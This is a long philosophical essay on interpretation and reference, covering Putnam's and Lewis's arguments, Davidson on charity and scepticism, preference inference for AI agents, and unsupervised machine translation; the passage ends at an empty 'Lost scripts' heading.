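A lasting bias can be impossible to detect from someone's choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only his choices. Suppose he is choosing restaurants, and he recognizes a good meal as good 90% of the time but also mistakes a bad meal for a good one 30% of the time. If half of a restaurant's meals are good, he will think 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them are. He will choose exactly like an unbiased person in a town where 60% of that restaurant's meals really are good and the other restaurants' rates are adjusted in the same way. An observer therefore can't tell the two people apart from their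 choices alone. In simulations with up to 800 choices, machine-learning classifiers did no better than guessing.

The observer may do better by intervening, as the interpreter did by leading the man out into the fog. Suppose someone has a confirmation bias, so that the more he expects an option to be good, the more easily he overlooks a bad result. If the observer makes the option fail every time, an unbiased person soon gives it up, while the biased person keeps choosing it. In the simulations, the observer could tell the two apart about 95% of the time after 16 forced failures in a row. But the same test can reveal nothing about someone with a fixed misperception, such as sometimes taking good results for bad ones. Biechy and colleagues note that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that nobody should fabricate outcomes for them.

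### Combining choices with what people say they want

A system could also ask people what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared asking people with learning from their choices. They had 267 people make 13 choices between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw a person's choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's choices in 13 new problems, and an agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71%. An agent needed to see only two past choices to predict as well as one that saw the instructions.

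The problem seems to be how people write instructions. When an AI system wrote them, agents that used the instructions did about as well as agents that saw the choices. When people had to pick one of the two agents to choose for them, they picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

Anyone who combines the two kinds of evidence must decide which to trust when they conflict. Ellis and Huang found that Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the written instructions in such cases. A person's words might be a better guide than his choices if he chose carelessly, but a worse one if he was trying to sound sensible.

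Predicting choices is also easier than finding out what people want. Someone may prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Standard decision theory counts this as inconsistent, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance divided by four. An agent that predicts both choices gets a perfect score in Ellis and Huang's experiment. To choose well for this person, it would also have to know whether one of the choices was a mistake, and if so which. People who have thought carefully about such examples disagree about that, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

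## Choosing between interpretations that fit equally well

Suppose an interpreter has made sensible assumptions about what a man believes and wants, and has worked out the truth conditions of every sentence in his language. She still has to decide what his individual words refer to. In Quine's example, she has to choose between rabbits and parts of rabbits, which are in the same place. Some other choices are much stranger but fit her evidence just as well.

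### Changing what every word refers to

In a farmyard that contains only a goat, a hut and a well, the ordinary interpretation is that "Ona" names the goat, "Pell" the hut and "Tam" the well. On a second interpretation, each name refers instead to the next thing in the order goat, hut, well and back to the goat. To compensate, each predicate now applies to a thing exactly when it used to apply to the thing before it in that order. The table uses English for the predicate.

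| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| "Ona" names | the goat | the hut |
| "Pell" names | the hut | the well |
| "Tam" names | the well | the goat |
| "is wet" applies to the goat if | the goat is wet | the well is wet |
| "is wet" applies to the hut if | the hut is wet | the goat is wet |
| "is wet" applies to the well if | the well is wet | the hut is wet |

Ordinarily, "Ona is wet" is true if the goat is wet. After the move, "Ona" names the hut, but "is wet" applies to the hut if the goat is wet, so the sentence has the same truth condition. "Ona is next to Tam" ordinarily means that the goat is next to the well. After the move, the names pick out the hut and the goat, and "is next to" holds between them if the things one place before them, the goat and the well, are next to each other. The truth condition is again the same. Even "Everything is wet"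 is still true only if all three are wet.

The man could point at the goat and say "This is Ona", but the interpreter can also shift the reference of "this" by one place, from the goat to the hut.

The method, which philosophers call the permutation argument, works for any number of things in any order. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) gives an example in which "that puffin" refers to a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri. *The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) gives the general argument that if a theory of meaning only has to get whole sentences right, and many assignments of reference do that, then there is no fact about what the words refer to. Williams thinks we can probably accept this about rabbits and brief stages of rabbits, but it is much harder to accept that "London" refers to Sydney as much as it refers to London.

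### Putnam's argument

Reassigning the names leaves every false sentence false. In work published from 1977 onwards, Hilary Putnam argued for the stronger claim that a suitable choice of reference can make any consistent theory true, whatever the world is like.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, explains the argument with a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" by saying that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The name then refers to whoever did them. This works because the detective's other words already refer to things. But suppose all our words got their reference this way at once, from everything we believe. Any interpretation that made our beliefs true would then be correct.

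Such interpretations are easy to find. For example, a theory might say that there is a raven, every raven is black, and something black is not a raven. In a world that contains only three white pebbles, all three claims are true if "raven" applies to the first pebble and "black" applies to the first and second. Any consistent theory can be made true in this way if the world contains enough things. Putnam concluded that if a theory passed every test we could give it, it could not be false.

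Lewis found this impossible to believe, so he looked for a further constraint on reference. An obvious candidate is that a word refers to whatever causes us to use it. This would stop "raven" from referring to pebbles, since pebbles don't cause our talk of ravens. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". We can add the sentence "Words refer to what causes us to use them" to everything else we believe, and then interpret "causes" in a way that makes the new sentence true too.

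Lewis answered that a word's referent must really be what causes us to use the word. It isn't enough for the sentence stating this constraint to come out true. Similarly, if a notice says that a bridge can carry ten tonnes, a driver could reinterpret "tonne" so that the notice allows his twenty-tonne lorry, but the bridge would still collapse under it.

Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive. The constraint is part of a theorist's account of how speakers relate to the world, and the speakers don't have to believe it. A critic can then ask what gives the theorist's own words their reference. Lewis would say that the same constraint does. The critic will object that this answer uses the words whose reference is in question, but as Lewis remarked, "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". Stalnaker adds that any theory about how language relates to the world must be stated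 in a language. These replies seem right, but they show only that a constraint could work, and Lewis still had to find one.

### Natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) had already proposed a constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, on the things and properties that words refer to. Some properties mark real similarities between things, and Lewis called these more natural. He thought the most natural properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties were less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these had to be. Being silver, for example, is more natural than being metal, which is more natural than being green.

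Lewis proposed that the best interpretation balances fitting what speakers say with giving their words natural referents. Philosophers call this idea *reference magnetism* because it treats natural properties as attracting words when use leaves their reference open. Speakers needn't know which properties are natural. Lewis also denied that the constraint holds because speakers intend to refer to natural things, since those intentions would themselves need interpreting.

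In the farmyard example, this favours the ordinary interpretation, since "one place after something wet" takes longer to define than "wet". Naturalness also helps to pick out objects. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind him. The density and chemical make-up of the matter change abruptly at Bruce's edges, but not at the edges of the chunk.

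The best-known test case comes from Nelson Goodman. A thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so people's use of "green" up to now fits either property. The two interpretations differ on whether the word applies to green emeralds first dug up in 2100 or later. Under Lewis's rule, "green" means green, because grue things are less alike than green things.

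Whether "grue" or "green" has the longer definition depends on which words we start with, just as the simplest account of a person's rewards depended on the programming language. Suppose we started with "grue" and with "bleen", which applies to blue things examined before 2100 and green things not examined by then. We would have to define "green" as "grue and examined before 2100, or bleen and not examined before then". So we can't reject "grue" just because its definition is longer when we start with "green" and "blue". Lewis answers that the natural properties determine which words to start with.

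The word "grue" still refers to grue under Lewis's rule, because fit can outweigh naturalness. Goodman defined the word explicitly, so reading it as "green" would fit very badly with what people say about it. Lewis makes the same point about arithmetic, using an example from Saul Kripke. *Quaddition* gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. Suppose a student has never worked with numbers that large. Nothing she has done shows that she means addition rather than quaddition by "+", but Lewis thinks she means addition, because quaddition is less natural and nothing counts in its favour. She could use quaddition instead, but only by deciding to.

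Naturalness does not settle every choice. It helps little with the rain example, because dry weather seems about as natural a meaning for a word as rain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, naturalness selects rabbits over undetached rabbit parts, but Lewis thought the parts were "only a little, if any, less eligible".

Lewis also gave no rule for how much naturalness it takes to outweigh a worse fit. Such a rule is needed for the man who always mistakes fog for rain. "Raining" is a more natural meaning for "glip" than "raining or foggy", but his record strongly favours the second.

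Newton's word "mass" could have referred to rest mass or to relativistic mass, which increases with speed. For the earth, moving round the sun at 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newton's use of the word fitted both. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that there was no fact about which one Newton meant, and Lewis cited this as a mild indeterminacy that we can accept. Williams thinks we would now take Newton to have meant rest mass, which physicists find more interesting. If so, naturalness could help us interpret theoretical words, for which shared surroundings are least useful.

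### What Lewis held

Lewis preferred to start with beliefs and desires, and in 1984 he started with language only because Putnam had. Many philosophers have nonetheless taken him to mean that naturalness helps determine the meanings of words directly, so that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. He did write that reference consists partly in the "eligibility of the referent".

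In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson argues that naturalness matters to Lewis only because it affects what is reasonable to believe. Suppose a woman has seen many green emeralds and says "All emeralds are green." She has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue, which would mean that the ones no one examines before 2100 are blue. If "green" meant grue in her language, she would have no good reason to believe what she said. Her listeners would also be foolish to believe it on her word, since they know she has not seen those emeralds. A charitable interpreter therefore takes her to believe that emeralds are green, and can work out from this what her sentence means.

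Beliefs and desires need such a constraint too, because reversing both can leave behaviour unchanged, as with the man and his umbrella. *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want ordinary soup, or soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. If she both expects and wants the kangaroo, she has as much reason to order as someone who expects and wants ordinary soup. We can't tell which she wants by watching her, because she would see and do the same things in either case.

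Lewis proved a general version of this for a simplified model of belief and desire. His solution was that charity favours attitudes with natural contents. For example, it favours attributing to people a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

Schwarz thinks Lewis could have dropped naturalness without much loss, because we already know from common sense that people don't expect their soup to turn into a kangaroo. Elliott also thinks naturalness is inessential to Lewis's view, and only one of several principles of humanity. Naturalness doesn't explain why a basic craving for a saucer of mud is odd, since mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup.

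Weatherson argues that we need some ranking of properties to learn anything about unobserved cases. Without one, the emeralds we have seen would give us no more reason to expect the next one to be green than to expect it to be blue, red or purple. But he thinks this ranking differs from the one we get from physics, because colours play almost no part in the basic laws of nature, yet we can safely generalise about them.

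The indirect reading seems right about beliefs and whole sentences, since it follows the order Lewis said he preferred. It does not help with the goat and the hut, because both interpretations give every sentence the same truth conditions. Schwarz argues that this would not have worried Lewis. On Lewis's account, people have conventions about when to utter whole sentences, but no convention to mean London by "London". A grammar can assign anything to single words as long as it gives whole sentences the right truth conditions.

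Williams, by contrast, gives naturalness a role here too. In 1975 Lewis said that we choose between such grammars by our ordinary standards for a good theory, but he worried that this was not objective. Williams points out that Lewis's later work supplied an objective standard of simplicity, on which a theory is simpler if it can be stated more briefly in terms of natural properties. By that standard, the grammar on which "Ona" names the hut is worse because it takes longer to state.

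### Beer, fridges and numbers

Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that naturalness can favour the wrong interpretation. Logicians can prove that a consistent theory has an interpretation by constructing one out of whole numbers. On this *arithmetical interpretation*, everything we say is about numbers. It is not a rearrangement of the ordinary interpretation, so we can't assume that its definitions are longer. They might even be shorter, since definitions of "beer" or "fridge" in terms of fundamental physics would be very long. Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, explains that Williams argues there could be worlds similar to ours in which the arithmetical interpretation is the best one.

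In Weatherson's reply, O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge", and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. This makes sense if the sentence is about beer. But if it states a fact about numbers, Daniels has no reason to walk to the fridge, and O'Leary probably doesn't know enough mathematics to have a reason to say it.

Michael Morreau suggested that walking to the fridge might itself be a reply, in a complicated sign language, to O'Leary's remark about numbers. Weatherson answers with an example of an action that took more effort. He once left Lower Manhattan with his family, including an infant, because the mayor had said a hurricane was coming. Nobody would go to that much trouble to make a point about numbers, especially to someone who could not see them make it.

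This reply protects the indirect version of Lewis's view, which has to make sense of what people do when they hear a sentence, but not a rule based only on which sentences people accept and how natural the referents are. Weatherson grants that such a rule is useful when we already know most of a language and want to know the meaning of one word, such as "green".

### Who ranks the properties

Some philosophers doubt that the world contains any ranking of properties for an interpreter to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their view that we mistake differences in our own concerns and purposes for differences in the world. Lewis replied that physics would then make no sense. When physicists discovered that neutrinos are not all alike, they found a real difference between them, and not merely that different neutrinos belong to different classes, which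 is true of any two things.

Lewis's argument is convincing for neutrinos, but an interpreter mostly deals with words for things like shoes and string. Williams says he has no idea how anyone would define these in terms of microphysics. One response is to count the properties studied by biology and geology as perfectly natural too, but we would still have to define shoes in terms of those properties.

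Another solution is to accept that some properties are more natural than others without explaining this by definitions. Williams points out that an interpreter has to rank whole interpretations, and a ranking of properties may not be enough to do this. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, differ only in what they assign to three words.

| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
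| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

Interpretation A gives more natural meanings than B to two words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none of them is best. If naturalness were the length of a definition, we could add up the lengths for each interpretation and choose the one with the lowest total, but we can't do this without definitions.

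A third possibility is to count a property as natural if the interpreter's own language has a short expression for it. Williams raises several problems for this. Suppose the French word "vert" covers slightly bluer shades than the English word "green". A ranking based on English would wrongly favour interpreting "vert" as "green". It would also work badly for creatures living among things that English has no words for.

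Weatherson's version does not require defining shoes in terms of physics, because it ranks properties by how much evidence we need before generalising about them. An interpreter already makes such judgements when she decides what it would be reasonable for a speaker to believe. But if the speaker finds it reasonable to generalise about different properties, the interpreter needs a reason to think that her own ranking is the right one to use.

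## Whether an interpreter could discover that most beliefs are false

An interpreter can check a speaker's beliefs only against her own. If they make the same mistakes, she will count his as truths. Under the principle of charity, she also rejects any reading that makes him mostly wrong by her standards, so she will find him mostly right whether he is or not. In the rain example, she would call the man reliable even if "glip" meant dry weather and he was nearly always wrong, so her verdict is not evidence that he is reliable.

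Sosa (2003), in *Davidson’s Epistemology*, discusses two claims that Barry Stroud found in Davidson's writings:

- The claim about interpreters: nobody could correctly interpret a speaker as mostly wrong by the interpreter's own standards.
- The claim about speakers: nobody's beliefs could be mostly false.

Even if an interpreter could not discover that most of a speaker's beliefs are false, it would not follow that most of them are true. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, objected that two people whose beliefs were mostly false might understand each other well because they agreed. Davidson held that a belief is about something only because of its place among many other beliefs. Colin McGinn replied that those other beliefs need not be true. For example, someone who mistakes a novel for history has many connected beliefs about its hero,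 and we can say what each one is about even though nearly all are false.

Nobody can coherently say "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining". Stroud thought that an interpreter likewise cannot coherently find most of the beliefs he attributes to people false, and that this was enough to answer a sceptic. Sosa replies with the example of someone who writes down the numbers 2, 5, 7, 3 and 8. None of these numbers could have been greater than 10, but he could have written a different list that included a number greater than 10. Similarly, even if I cannot coherently doubt any belief I now have, I can still think that my beliefs might have been mostly false.

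### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson tried to move from a claim about interpreters to a claim about speakers by imagining an interpreter who is never wrong about the world. He gave this six-step argument in *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (1977) and again in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983).

1. An interpreter can understand a speaker only if she finds him mostly right by her own standards.
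2. There could be an interpreter who knew everything about the world, including what causes the speaker to accept each sentence.
3. She could interpret him by the same method as anyone else.
4. She would therefore find him mostly right by her standards.
5. Her standards would be correct, because she would have no false beliefs.
6. So the speaker is mostly right.

Step 1 relies on the principle of charity. An omniscient interpreter who used the principle of humanity instead would ask what she would have believed in the speaker's place. If someone had given the speaker misleading evidence all his life, she might well conclude that most of his beliefs were false.

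Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, objected that step 6 follows only if the omniscient interpreter actually exists. Otherwise, the speaker's beliefs might be mostly true in a world that contained the interpreter but mostly false in ours. Edward (2026), in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson’s omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, describes two replies. Steven Reynolds imagined a world that differs from ours only in containing the interpreter. The speaker has the same beliefs in both worlds, so if they are mostly true there, they are mostly true here too. Anthony Brueckner suggested that the interpreter need not live in the speaker's world, as long as she knows everything about it. These replies seem good enough, since adding a silent observer would not change whether it is raining or what people believe about the rain.

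Ludwig's objection is harder to answer. A sceptic can accept step 1 and argue that if our beliefs were mostly false, someone who knew everything could not find us mostly right, so she could not understand us. Anyone who assumes in step 3 that she could understand us is therefore assuming that we are mostly right, which is what Davidson wanted to prove.

Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, defends a version of the argument in which we interpret the omniscient person. He argues that because the sceptic speaks a language whose sentences are true or false, there could be someone who spoke that language and believed all and only its true sentences. We could presumably understand her, since she would speak our language, but we might then find that she disagreed with us about nearly everything. Ward would reply that too much disagreement makes understanding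 impossible, but then the sceptic can again doubt that we could understand her.

The rain example suggests that omniscience would not help the interpreter. Even if she also knew tomorrow's weather and the chemistry of clouds, both readings of "glip" would still fit, and she would choose between them only because of step 1.

Step 2 has its own difficulties. An interpreter who knew everything would already know what the speaker believed and would have nothing to interpret. Crane and Svoboda, in *Causation, interpretation and omniscience*, therefore consider an interpreter who starts with only the physical facts, and ask what kind of fact her own beliefs are. Davidson cannot count them as physical facts, because he thought that beliefs do not go beyond what an interpreter could find out. But she is never wrong, so a causal law must connect a cat's being on a mat with her belief that it is there,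 and Crane and Svoboda argue that such laws connect only physical facts. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2007) attributes the implausibility of Davidson's argument to the suggestion that an omniscient interpreter would use the same methods as a fallible human, and offers a remedy on which "belief" is ambiguous.

### The causal account

Davidson withdrew the omniscient interpreter argument in 1999. In a reply that Sosa quotes, he said that it "does not advance my case" and that he regretted such "sorties into science fiction", including Swampman. He added that if he could make his case with an omniscient interpreter, he could make it better without one. Two years later, he wrote that there was no paper he would more like to rewrite than *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge*.

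Davidson wanted instead to show that most beliefs are true by using his causal account of content, on which the plainest beliefs are about whatever normally causes them. If fires generally cause a child to accept a sentence, then the sentence is true when there is a fire, so the child will mostly accept it when it is true. This argument doesn't require comparing the child's beliefs with an interpreter's, because whatever gave the child's simplest sentences their meaning also makes them mostly true when the child accepts them.

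Davidson thought that sceptics sometimes wrongly infer that all our beliefs might be false together because any one of them might be false. Similarly, any ticket in a raffle might lose, but they cannot all lose if one has to win.

Like Ludwig, Sosa doubts that a speaker must have encountered the things his words are about, since someone might be born disposed to respond to them in the right way. A person who had never been near a fire might then understand "fire" and falsely believe that he had seen hundreds. Davidson would have denied this, as he denied that Swampman means anything by "house". But he later said that his argument seemed to depend partly on "a view of the way people are", and not only on a priori reasoning. Such an argument would be enough for an interpreter of human beings, but it weakens the claim that no possible thinker could be mostly wrong.

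Davidson also had to explain which of a sentence's many causes the sentence is about, and triangulation did not fully settle that. He nevertheless wrote, in a passage that Eelink quotes, that anyone who accepts his account "can tell the sceptic to get lost", although he denied that he had set out to refute the sceptic.

### A brain in a vat

Suppose a computer has always supplied a brain in a vat with signals that give it experiences like ours. A certain state of the computer regularly causes the brain to accept "It is raining", and rain never has. On the causal account, the sentence is therefore about that state, and the brain is usually right. This conflicts with our natural judgment that nearly all its beliefs are false, since it seems to believe that it has hands and is walking in the rain. Putnam argued in 1981, for similar reasons, that such a brain could not think about real vats.

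Davidson might have denied that the brain has any beliefs, since nobody else is responding to the same things. But if it does have true beliefs about its computer, someone who wonders whether he is such a brain will get no comfort from the causal account. On that account, most of his beliefs are true whether he lives among rain and trees or in a vat, though in a vat they would be about something else. His difficulty is much like the interpreter's with "glip", because he can change his view of his surroundings as long as he also changes his view of what his words mean.

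He might reply that he is thinking about rain, which a brain in a vat cannot do, so he is not in a vat. But a sceptic can ask how he knows that his thought is about rain and not about a state of a computer. Thomas Nagel, whom Sosa discusses, saw only two ways to avoid Davidson's conclusion. One was to doubt whether we are capable of significant thought at all. The other was Platonism, the view that we can think about abstract things that exist independently of us and of the physical world.

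The result is different if someone took over a man's brain only last night, while he slept. Sosa uses a case like this to show how much error Davidson's argument permits. If the man spent forty years among real rain and trees, his words still have their old meanings this morning. When he thinks "It is raining", he is thinking about rain, and he is wrong. Everything he believes about the room around him may be false too, although he is still right that rain is wet, that trees have roots and that he has a brother.

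### What "most" means

Counting Paul's true beliefs about the man with a martini gave different results for different lists, and the same problem affects the proportion of a person's beliefs that are true. Suppose a man has ten separate beliefs, one of which is false. He presumably also accepts any statement that joins some of them with "and". Including the original ten, there are 1,023 of these statements, and 512 are false because they include the mistake. Joining the ten with "or" instead also gives 1,023 statements, but the original mistake is the only false one. So about half of his beliefs are false on the first list, and about one in a thousand on the second.

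Ward follows Bruce Vermazen in reading Davidson's "most" as being about which kinds of belief are true rather than how many. Quine compared beliefs to a network, in which the ones near the centre count for more. Davidson sometimes said that our view of the world is largely correct "in its plainest features". On this reading, a speaker is mostly right if he is right about the ordinary matters that give his other words their meaning.

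This makes the claim easier to believe, but it also allows for more false beliefs. Ward considers an objection based on Thomas Kuhn's history of scientific revolutions. Scientists in the past held coherent theories that we now reject, so later scientists may reject most of ours. Davidson answered that we can recognise an old theory as a rival to our own only because we share many beliefs with the people who held it. Ward admits that this does not show that the shared beliefs are true. Even if they are, they may only be beliefs about where a planet appeared or when a piece of iron rusted, and every theory built on them could still be false.

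### A village that is wrong about a fever

For centuries many Europeans believed that bad air from marshes caused malaria. An interpreter who knows that mosquitoes spread the disease could discover that everyone in a village makes the same mistake.

The interpreter can identify the villagers' word for the disease because they are right about so much else. They apply it to people who have fits of shivering and sweating every other day, and they know the disease is more common near marshes and in warm months. She can identify their word for air from what they say about wind and breathing. If they also accept a sentence that seems to mean "Marsh air causes the fever", she can conclude that the whole village is wrong about the cause.

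To follow the principle of charity, she might take "marsh air" to mean mosquitoes, which would make the sentence true. But the villagers say that marsh air smells and has no wings, and they have another word for mosquitoes, so she would have to count many of their true beliefs as false. She can also hang nets over some of the beds to keep out mosquitoes but let in air. If the villagers expect the people under the nets to fall ill anyway, their belief is about air. If those people fall ill much less often than their neighbours, the villagers have a reason to change their minds.

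An interpreter who also believed in marsh air would translate the sentence the same way and count it as true. She would understand the villagers just as well, but she would not discover their mistake by interpreting them. She could learn from the nets that she and the villagers were wrong.

Stoutland's *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II* quotes Davidson's remark that people must have "endless true beliefs" about a thing before they can have any belief about it, true or false. The villagers can meet this requirement with ordinary beliefs about who is ill and when, without having heard of parasites. Davidson seemed to require more when he doubted that any of the ancients believed the earth was flat.

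The villagers could also be wrong about thunder, the stars and why children resemble their parents. Davidson's argument doesn't limit how many such errors they can make at once. But if they also seemed to call healthy people feverish and dry hillsides marshes, the interpreter would lose her reasons for translating their words that way. She could not say that the villagers were wrong about malaria, because she would no longer know that they were talking about it.

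Stoutland mentions another reason to think that most beliefs are true: people have survived by acting on them. This is an ordinary empirical argument that needs no theory of interpretation. But it does little to rule out mistakes like the villagers'. People who avoided marshes because of the air also avoided the mosquitoes, so their false belief helped them survive.

### A single disputed claim

Davidson accepted that "any particular belief or set of beliefs" about the world may be false. We might still infer that if most beliefs are true, each one is at least probably true. Sosa objects that this inference would support an astrologer's beliefs as much as an astronomer's, so we would need some other way to choose between them.

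It would also support both sides of every dispute. If half a village thinks the well is poisoned and the other half thinks it isn't, half the villagers are wrong about the well, even if each is right about 99% of everything else. Disputed claims are also not a fair sample of what people believe, because people seldom keep disagreeing about things they can easily check by looking.

In his later replies, Davidson said that we are justified in taking our perceptual beliefs to be true, even when they are false and even if we have never heard of his argument. If an astronomer and an astrologer both believe they saw a bright point of light near the moon last night, Davidson's claim gives some support to that belief, but none to what either concludes from it.

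## Trials on unknown languages: machine translation, decipherment and animal calls

Computer programs offer a practical test of how far an interpreter could get without a dictionary. Since 2017, researchers have built programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of texts, without any example translations. These programs have less evidence than Davidson's interpreter because they are given what people wrote but not the circumstances in which they wrote it. Researchers make up for this by assuming that speakers of both languages talk about similar things in similar proportions.

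### Matching two vocabularies

The method, called unsupervised machine translation, first processes each language separately. A program analyses a large body of text and assigns every word a position, given by a few hundred numbers, so that words with similar neighbours in sentences lie close together. "Goat" ends up near "sheep" and far from "parliament". In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that these arrangements have similar shapes in different languages, even ones as different as English and Vietnamese. They used 5,000 known word pairs to fit one arrangement onto another.

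Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the word pairs. Their program rotates the cloud of English words, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. A second program classifies single words as coming from either the rotated English cloud or the Spanish one. The first program adjusts the rotation to make this classification as hard as possible. It then picks out common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, uses them as a provisional dictionary, and calculates the rotation that fits them best.

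Other methods compare the similarities between words within each language, as *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) explains. Suppose that in English the similarity is 0.7 between "goat" and "milk", 0.3 between "milk" and "rain", and 0.2 between "goat" and "rain". In the other language, it is 0.7 between "mib" and "sul", 0.3 between "sul" and "dak", and 0.2 between "mib" and "dak". The numbers match only if "mib" means goat, "sul" means milk and "dak" means rain. If "goat" and "milk" had been equally similar to "rain", we could not have told which of them "mib" matched.

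Conneau and colleagues tested their program on 1,500 English words, with 200,000 possible translations for each. The table gives the percentage it got right, next to the results of a similar program that started with 5,000 word pairs.

| From English to | No word pairs | 5,000 word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 |
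| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 |

The same idea works between AI models. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues matched one model's numerical representations of text with another's, without any passages that they knew both models had processed. This is perhaps less surprising than matching two human languages, because such models learn from much the same writing.

### Translating back and forth

Translating a sentence word by word with a dictionary gives only a crude result. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) starts with such translations and improves them in rounds. In each round, the program does two exercises. In the first, it takes a French sentence, drops about a tenth of the words, shuffles the rest slightly, and learns to restore the original. In the second, it translates a French sentence into English as well as it currently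 can, and learns to recover the French from the result. The English may be bad, but the French target is a sentence that somebody actually wrote. The program does the same with English sentences, and as its translations improve, they give it better material to learn from.

The word-by-word translation of one French photo caption was "a photo a street crowded in city". After three rounds, the program produced "a picture of a crowded street in a city".

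Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. Scores on different tests are not comparable. On news articles translated from English to French, this first system scored 15.05, compared with 6.28 for word-by-word translation and 27.97 for the same kind of program trained on real translations. In the same year, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) reported a score of 15.56 from French to English.

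Progress was quick. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) used a different design and scored 26.22 from English to French, and *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reached 28.1. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) scored 22.5 from English to German, half a point more than the winner of a 2014 competition whose entrants could learn from real translations.

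Lample, Ott and colleagues nevertheless call the task "ill-posed", because there are many ways to pair the sentences of two languages. Translating back and forth does not remove the alternatives, since a program that turned the German for "four" into "eight" and the German for "eight" into "four" could undo both mistakes on the way back. Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, found a similar mistake, in which "Vier Karten" (four maps) became "Eight things". They point out that training on back-and-forth translation rewards any reversible code, whether or not it translates anything.

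They showed this with a toy problem in which one language consisted of lower-case letters and the other of capitals. The program was supposed to change the case, but copying the letters unchanged let it recover the originals just as well. When each letter started in the same position as its capital, the program learned to change the case in all ten trials. When they started in different positions, it did so in only two. The initial matching of words therefore strongly affects which translation the program learns when several fit equally well.

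### When the method fails

In *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020), Marchisio, Duh and Koehn varied how similar the two collections of texts were. They used United Nations documents, which exist in several languages, and ordinary web pages.

| Texts the program learned from | French to English | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|
| UN documents paired with their translations | 29.9 | 26.9 |
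| The same UN documents in both languages, unpaired | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents in each language | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents in one language, English web pages | 3.9 | 0.7 |

A program that learned from French and English web pages scored 22.4, so the web pages were not the problem. Training failed when diplomats wrote one collection and the general public wrote the other. Chance also affected the results, since a repeat of the French run in the last row scored 17.4. Translation into English scored 0.2 from Sinhala and 0.4 from Nepali, languages with little good text available.

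Kim and colleagues found that even the dates of the texts affected how well a program translated. A program trained on 28.6 million sentences of Chinese news from 1995 to 2008 and a similar amount of recent English news scored 1.9 when translating from English to Chinese. When trained on only 1.7 million sentences in each language, from news websites of roughly the same years, it scored 15.1. They also found that, for German and English, training on 50,000 translated sentences gave better results than training on 100 million untranslated ones in each language.

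These failures show that the method assumes writers in both languages say similar things, whether or not those things are true. If French and English writers had both blamed marsh air for malaria, their shared mistake would have made the words easier to match. If only the French had blamed it, the program would have been more likely to match their words for marsh air with "mosquitoes". This assumption is closer to the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter expects speakers to make our mistakes, than to the principle of charity. But an interpreter following the principle of humanity would allow for diplomats having different things to talk about, and these programs could not.

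Later programs learned many languages at once, and Marchisio and colleagues credit one of them with the first good results for Sinhala and Nepali. The large language models that people now use for translation also learn from text in many languages, but they are a poor test of interpretation without a dictionary. In 2023 Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training text of Google's PaLM, which nobody had set out to include. Earlier experiments may have had a milder form of this problem. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that its separate collections of texts might contain some human translations.

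### Lost scripts

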